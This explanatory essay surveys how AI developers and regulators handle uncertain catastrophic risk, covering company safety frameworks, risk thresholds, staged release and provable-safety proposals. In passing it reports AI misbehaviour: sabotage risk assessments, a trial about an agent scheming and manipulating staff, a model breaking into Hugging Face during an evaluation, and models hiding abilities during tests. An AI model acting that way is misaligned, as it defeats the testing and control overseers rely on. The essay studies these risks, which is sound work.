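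An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". A court hearing would protect developers from an arbitrary ban. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would require the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk, a standard suited to dangers that have already been demonstrated. If tests could not show whether the danger existed, the government would probably lose. Anthropic's own safety policy has treated inconclusive tests very differently.

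### Safeguards for a danger that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was this capable, but said that "clearly ruling out" the danger was not possible for this model, although it had been for every earlier one.

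One of Anthropic's trials shows why the evidence was ambiguous. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People who used only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also used Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic judged this increase too close to its level of concern to dismiss. But the groups were small, and someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out in a laboratory.

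The ASL-3 protections included classifiers, separate AI programs that detect and block dangerous weapons-related requests and answers. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, the numerical settings a thief would need to run a copy without the classifiers.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability, but it treated the system as High as a precaution and turned on the matching safeguards. In February 2026, it took the same approach to the risk of hacking with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

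In effect, both companies compared their capability threshold with the highest level of ability that the evidence allowed, instead of with their best estimate. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, as it does when a regulator compares a risk threshold with an upper bound. This rule was practical for the companies because they could still release their products. If Claude Opus 4 was weaker than Anthropic feared, the mistake wasted some computing power and wrongly blocked some questions from biologists, a far smaller loss than if the rule had kept the model off the market.

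### What the company frameworks require

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development mainly when it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promises to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

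Anthropic said one reason for the change was that risks are difficult to measure. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model does too well on tests for anyone to rule out a danger, but the tests do not prove that the danger is real. The company had responded by adding safeguards, but found that the uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments and competitors to act as well. Critics saw the new version as abandoning the policy's central promise. It removed a restriction that would have applied even if Anthropic's competitors carried on.

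The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model rated High. Models rated Critical, a more dangerous level, also require safeguards during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, although it promises to announce the change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

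The framework applies these ratings to three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To join the list, a danger must meet five conditions, including being measurable, so that tests can track the ability behind it. OpenAI puts some other dangers, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests, in a separate group for further research, and these do not trigger safeguards in the same way. A risk that nobody can measure may therefore get less protection under this framework than an equally serious risk that can be measured.

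The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches them. The size of this safety margin depends on how much a model's abilities could grow between tests. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which the framework does not express as a probability.

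### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic publishes some of the most explicit statements of remaining risk. In February 2026 it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging its users' or developers' work, and called it "very low but not negligible". Two months later, it judged the same kind of risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

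These reports follow the reporting rule because they do not treat the absence of observed sabotage as proof of zero risk. They also explain their reasoning, so outsiders can challenge it. But without a number, nobody can compare the result with a risk threshold. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and the British nuclear regulator would treat those two figures very differently. The second report's comparison with earlier models gives the direction of change, but "higher" could mean 10% higher or ten times as high.

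Some of the judgements behind such reports are informal. By early 2026, Claude had passed nearly all of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. To help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, the company surveyed 16 of its staff, and none thought the model could do so within three months. The staff were judging their employer's product, and the zero-failure rule gives no bound here because their 16 opinions are not independent trials of the model.

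### What covers a danger without a name?

The precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 addressed dangers that people had discussed for years. Experts had described how a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, and testers had designed tasks to measure that risk. "We cannot rule it out" meant that those tests had not settled a specific question. If nobody has thought of a harm, there is no test for it, and so no inconclusive result to trigger the safeguard. A classifier that looks for questions about pathogens would not detect the harm either.

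Some company measures do not depend on the type of harm, so they can also cover harms that nobody has listed. Storing a model's weights securely prevents any misuse by thieves. Releasing a model to a few users first limits the damage from any fault that appears quickly. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevented any harm that the evaluations could have caused online.

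The laws in force offer less protection against risks that cannot be measured. The EU Code's open-ended tests and monitoring after release may uncover a new danger, and its list of possible safeguards includes staged access. SB 53 covers any way a model might evade its developer's control, even one nobody expected, but only if the risk of evasion itself was foreseeable and the harm large enough.

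The draft SAFE AI Act would go further in two ways. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would then have a reason to guard against failures that no regulator had listed, although no company could pay in full for a catastrophe. The draft would also let a federal AI centre require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". These bounds would apply before anyone had identified a harm, and would give testers more time to find one.

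## What should a regulator do while understanding is low?

Slowing the growth of AI capabilities would give testers more time, but a regulator still has to decide what to allow in the meantime. Researchers have proposed at least six policies. Some are meant to work despite weak estimates of risk, while others keep a system off the market until the evidence is strong.

### Let risk estimates inform the decision

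Koessler and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable even though nobody can yet measure it well. They propose that a regulator or company set a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack. Analysts then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the company makes most of its decisions by testing for that ability.

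Setting a risk limit first has practical advantages. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology. Measuring both risks in deaths or dollars makes them comparable. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to argue later that whatever risk it estimated is acceptable.

The scope of a risk threshold affects how strict it should be. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the old ones. If an AI regulator took a limit meant for all misuse and applied it separately to each of 20 scenarios, it would allow up to 20 times the intended risk.

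Koessler and colleagues do not want decisions to rest on the risk estimate alone, because companies can bias it downwards and nobody can check it well. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators. The company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate.

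Since 2024, companies have adopted the capability thresholds but have mostly not justified them by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not state one. By June 2025, models were approaching the companies' own limits. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within months might reach the critical level. They object that Google alone decided where the threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

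This policy is easy to comply with, but "inform" is vague. According to Koessler and colleagues, legitimate considerations include whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon. An official who approves a system despite an estimate above the threshold has broken no rule. Requiring the official to publish a reason would at least expose the decision to criticism.

### Use the pessimistic end of the range

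*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a stricter way to handle uncertainty about "uplift", the extra success that people achieve with an AI model's help. To check that uplift is below the threshold, a developer can compare either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval with the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the report recommends collecting a larger sample.

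Suppose a regulator will not accept a model that raises novices' success at a hazardous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. In a study with 50 people in each group, 16% succeed with the model and 10% without it. The estimated uplift of 6 points is within the limit, but the 95% interval extends to about 19 points, so the model fails if the regulator judges it by the upper end. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 540 people in each group to bring the upper end down to 10 points.

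Using the upper end gives the developer a reason to run bigger studies. Because a large study can detect a tiny uplift, Raman and colleagues set the threshold at a "substantial" increase rather than any detectable one, to avoid punishing developers for measuring well.

They add several margins of safety. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, the threshold might be set halfway to a human expert's ability. Some thresholds should be set as if the model had no built-in safeguards, because users can often get round them or remove them with further training. Developers should also avoid comparing a new model only with models already on the market. If ten successive models each add one percentage point of uplift over the last, each release looks harmless, but the total uplift is ten points.

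Another recommendation is "purpose limitation", which would let a regulator bar AI from sensitive uses such as healthcare and lending when the risk estimates are highly uncertain, even if the central estimate is low. People could still use the same model to draft letters.

A ban on medical use may deny patients a helpful diagnostic tool because nobody has paid for a large enough study. It is also hard to enforce for a general-purpose model, since patients can still ask the model about chest pain even if hospitals don't install it.

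The more serious weakness is that a confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among the study's participants. A sample of 10,000 people could give a very narrow interval and still not show whether a laboratory exercise resembles a real attack, or whether attackers might use a route the study did not include.

### Assess the understanding itself

An official can approve a long safety case without understanding it, especially if an AI system helped write it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two documents to accompany a safety case. The Understanding Basis explains why the available knowledge is sufficient for a particular decision. The Personal Understanding Statement records whether the decision-maker understands it.

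The Understanding Basis applies four checks to the safety case:

- *Internal coherence*: the argument is valid and survives attempts to refute it.
- *Tethering*: the claims rest on evidence from a trustworthy source.
- *Felicitous falsehoods*: the simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision. A frictionless surface is one in physics.
- *External coherence*: the case agrees with outside knowledge, or explains why it differs.

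For the personal statement, decision-makers must be able to explain the case, reason through it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. They may rely on experts for some parts if they can justify that trust. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An official may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters, but a gap in understanding is a reason to wait if the decision depends on it.

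The kind of evidence to expect depends on whether the system exists and how thoroughly people can test it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Main evidence | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists and people can test it directly | Measurements and operating experience | The answer, within a known tolerance |
| 2. It exists but is too open-ended to test fully | Tests, similar systems, and theory to extend the results | Part of the answer |
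| 3. It does not exist yet but is of a known kind | Earlier systems, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable |
| 4. Nothing like it has existed | Analogy, history and disputed theory | The quality of the reasoning |

A finished chatbot belongs in the second regime, but the decision whether to train a much more capable successor belongs in the third or fourth. Barrett and colleagues recommend designing both the system and the decision to move a case towards the second regime, for example by adding outside controls or deploying gradually.

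Their main trial concerned an invented company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent to write its software. The danger was that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the exercise, playing both the experts who write the case and the manager who decides.

The team began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was not capable of harmful scheming. They found that RobotCorp could not rely on this case. It depended on Google's internal oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. Reviewers had also interpreted "severe harm" in the case as more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team then restricted the agent to product development and added controls. They used a guide to the risks from human insiders to find dangers they had missed,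 such as an AI manipulating employees.

The exercise also changed the imaginary manager's question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This helps a regulator, who may find a smaller question that the available knowledge can answer.

The trial did not show that the method makes decisions safer. The team wrote tests of the manager's understanding, but nobody took them, and the team gathered no evidence that the new controls would work. RobotCorp's safety claim included a target of 1 in 10,000, but the team did not derive that figure or assess confidence in it. The team also did not compare the method with another, and it had support from the method's developer.

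The second trial, only a sketch, applied the method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause human extinction. Barrett and colleagues outlined an Understanding Basis but had no time to produce a personal statement. They found the structure useful for exposing assumptions, such as the book's focus on an international treaty over other remedies.

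The method takes time, and in a large organisation a chief executive may defer to a technical director, who defers to somebody else. Good understanding also doesn't necessarily mean low risk. An official who can explain precisely why nobody can predict a model's behaviour would pass much of the test but still have no bound on the risk.

### Let exposure grow with the evidence

A regulator can allow a small release first and a larger one if nothing goes wrong. Raman and colleagues think that requiring developers to make a safety case would encourage such phased releases. Medicine already works this way, and so did Waymo's expansion from city to city.

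A regulator can use the zero-failure rule to choose the size of each stage. If the next stage has as many uses as all the earlier ones combined, and the failure rate is at the 95% upper limit, the expected number of failures in that stage is three. Each such stage doubles the total number of uses, so growing from 1,000 uses to a billion takes 20 stages. A company that multiplied the total by ten at each stage would need only six stages, but the expected number of failures at the limit would rise to 27 per stage.

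Each release stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. If an AI product caused harm as slowly as felbamate did, and the company waited five months at each of 20 stages, the full release would take more than eight years, and most AI models would be obsolete long before then.

Staging works best when users in the early stages resemble those who come later. A company that begins with vetted hospital researchers learns how the model works for them, but not what criminals would do with it. Larger releases can also bring new kinds of failure, because more copies of the model interact with one another. And if the company publishes the weights at any stage, it cannot return to a more limited release.

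The policy also assumes that the public can survive the first failure. Three minor injuries in a stage might be tolerable, but not three epidemics.

Harm can occur even before the first stage. Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that a new OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barrett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account that this happened during an evaluation, and consider it more a failure of security engineering than a new type of problem. But the incident still means that a regulator should treat testing inside the company as a stage, with its own limits on what the model can reach.

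### Demand proof of a very low risk

In testimony to the US Senate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that developers should rigorously demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines must (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he later reasoned that if one nuclear meltdown in 10 million years is acceptable, the limit on the risk of human extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform's summary of a December 2025 podcast gives the limit as less than 1 in 100 million a year.

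The size of the possible loss is a better argument for Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year than the practice of nuclear regulators. Russell started from a figure of 1 in 10 million, but the American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times higher. A limit 10 to 100 times stricter than that benchmark would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. With eight billion people at risk, limits in that range would allow an expected 8,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, compared with 80 under Russell's limit.

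Russell also says that today's systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same article reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google have put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and 10%, without giving a yearly rate. Spread evenly over a century, 10% comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year, but such figures are personal judgements with no record to support them.

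No developer could use the methods described so far to show that it meets the limit. Testing cannot show this because the harm can happen only once, and an argument would have to be almost certainly free of error. Suppose a reader would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year if the developer's argument were flawed. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to bring the total risk under 1 in 100 million a year. Published science has a far higher error rate.

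For any AI that could plausibly cause extinction, the demand therefore amounts to a ban until somebody invents a better kind of evidence. Russell seems to accept this. He told the Senate that moving towards human-level general AI with current levels of safety and "weak technical understanding" was an unacceptable risk.

He also proposed a more modest start, which would require developers to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal certain state secrets or defame real people. A system that crossed one of these "red lines" would have to be removed from the market immediately, and every copy of an openly published model would need code that lets a regulator shut it down. Russell calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety, and expects them to push companies into research on controllable systems. Developers may be unable to meet even these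 requirements, since nobody can currently prove that a chatbot will never defame anyone.

A ban would delay the benefits of advanced AI, possibly including new medicines, and one country acting alone might only move the work elsewhere. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so unilaterally. According to Gardels, one of them told Russell that governments would not act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A ban therefore depends on agreement among several governments more than any of the other five policies does.

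The strict number need not apply to every AI system. In remarks to NDTV, Russell asked governments to set "acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A regulator could set a lenient limit for a program that sorts photographs, because its worst failure would do little harm. It is hard to decide which systems could plausibly cause extinction when their abilities are uncertain.

### Build systems that allow a proof

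If nobody can prove that today's models are safe, engineers could try to build systems that can be proved safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a programme for doing this, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

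For an AI that controls the traffic lights at a crossroads, the world model would cover how the signals respond to commands and how often a lamp or cable fails. The specification might require the chance of green lights in both directions at once to stay below one in a billion per hour. The verifier would check a proof that no sequence of traffic could lead the controller to break this limit.

This works even if nobody understands the AI. A simple program can check each command before it reaches the lights and reject any that lacks a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may be hard and could be left to another AI. The risk bound would then depend on the checker, the specification and the world model instead of the network's internal mechanism.

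Engineers can also verify a network directly if it is small enough. Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons that either pass on a number or output zero. That gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons, so the method has to rule out large groups of them at once. Later tools handle much bigger networks, but mostly to answer narrow questions, such as whether small changes to one picture could alter its label.

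Christensen and colleagues went further by checking every entry in their simplified collision-avoidance tables. Both results concern networks that, unlike language models, have only a few numerical inputs and a precise definition of the right answer.

### Bounding harm without knowing which theory is true

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked on a risk bound for more complicated settings, where nobody is sure how the world behaves. They consider a guardrail that weighs many theories and blocks an action if a plausible one predicts too high a chance of harm.

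The guardrail gives each theory a starting weight and updates the weights with Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Misleading data can temporarily lower the true theory's weight, but the chance that this weight will ever fall below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. If the guardrail keeps every theory above that level, it keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the true theory is kept, the highest chance of harm under any of the kept theories is an upper bound on the real chance.

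Suppose there are 1,000 theories with equal starting weights, and δ is 1%. The guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least 1 in 100,000. After some data, three remain:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| B | 9.99% | 1 in a million |
| C | 0.01% | 1 in 50 |

The weighted average is about 2 in a million, but the guardrail uses 1 in 50 because the data do not yet rule out theory C. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000, the guardrail blocks the action. More data could rule out theory C, and the guardrail would then allow the action. A guardrail this cautious will block many harmless actions while little is known.

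The method is hard to use when the risk limit is very small. The guardrail can drop the true theory from its list with probability δ, so meeting Russell's limit would require a δ below 1 in 100 million. The guardrail would then have to keep theories with extremely little support. The bound also applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up when an agent takes a million actions a day.

The guardrail also needs an AI that estimates harm honestly. If the estimator had goals of its own, it could understate the danger of actions that served them. Barrett and colleagues cite *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) as an example of a different approach to training that might produce safer systems. This research could make the guardrail's estimates more trustworthy, but a regulator cannot yet apply it to the frontier models already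 in use.

### What if the world model is wrong?

A proof about the traffic lights applies to the real lights only if the model describes them correctly. If an electrician has swapped two cables, the controller can send safe commands and still cause a crash, so the bound would be false even though the proof is valid. Bengio's guardrail has the same problem if its list of theories omits the true one, because no amount of data can raise the weight of a missing theory.

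The objection is another form of completeness uncertainty, so a regulator has to add the chance of an important omission to the proved bound, as for any argument that might be flawed. Engineers can reduce the danger by comparing the model's predictions with events and switching to a simple backup when the two differ. This helps with swapped cables, which would show up quickly, but not with an omission that first shows up as the disaster itself.

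World models are most credible for small, engineered settings. For a system that gives advice on biology, the model would have to cover human bodies, laboratories and the intentions of strangers, and the specification would need a mathematical definition of harm. The programme therefore has an advantage for crossroads and power grids, but for a general-purpose assistant it shifts the hardest problem to building the world model.

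### Two cases

The six policies lead to different decisions on the same evidence. In a hypothetical example, a vision network recognises pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes. The regulator's limit is one missed pedestrian in 100,000 hours, and the engineers' best estimate is one in 500,000 hours. The network has completed 100,000 representative test hours without a miss, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of three misses in 100,000 hours.

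The other case is a new general-purpose model. On a test of how much it can help with biological weapons, it scores just below the capability threshold, but the confidence interval extends above the threshold. The experts' best estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 50,000, within a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The regulator's risk threshold is 1 in 10,000.

| Policy | Braking network | General-purpose model | Evidence that would change the decision |
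|---|---|---|---|
| Let risk estimates inform the decision | Allow sale | Allow release, and consider extra tests because the range is wide | A higher estimate of missed pedestrians; a score above the capability threshold |
| Use the pessimistic end | Wait | Refuse general release; bar medical and lending uses | 200,000 more hours without a miss; studies that bring the top of the range below the threshold |
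| Assess understanding | Allow sale if officials can explain which conditions the tests covered | Approve only a smaller step, such as funding controls | Officials' results on tests of understanding; proof that the controls work |
| Release in stages | Start with a small fleet | Start with vetted users and keep the weights private | The record at each stage, after enough time for harm to appear |
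| Demand proof of very low risk | Apply a limit for road deaths, with the burden on the maker | Refuse release | A nearly error-free argument that the yearly risk of extinction is below 1 in 100 million |
| Build provable systems | Allow sale with a verified backup that brakes when radar detects an obstacle | Allow only tasks whose outputs a verifier can check, such as formal mathematical proofs | Field data that contradict the world model, or support a wider one |

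The disagreement over the braking network is fairly easy to resolve. A fleet of 1,000 test cars running continuously could supply the missing 200,000 hours in just over eight days. The regulator could then allow sale under the pessimistic rule and still release the cars in stages, in case the test roads were unrepresentative.

No comparable test would settle the case of the general-purpose model, because even a large uplift study covers only part of the path to harm. The policies therefore differ mainly on who should bear the risk while the range of possible risk stays wide. Allowing release puts the risk on the public, while refusing it means the developer and the people the model would have helped bear the harm from delay.

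A regulator could combine the policies according to the severity of the possible harm, using staged release for harms that are limited and visible and demanding proof for irreversible ones. It would then need to sort new models into the two groups before release, most obviously with a capability threshold. But a model could end up in the lenient group if it hid its abilities during testing or had a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test.
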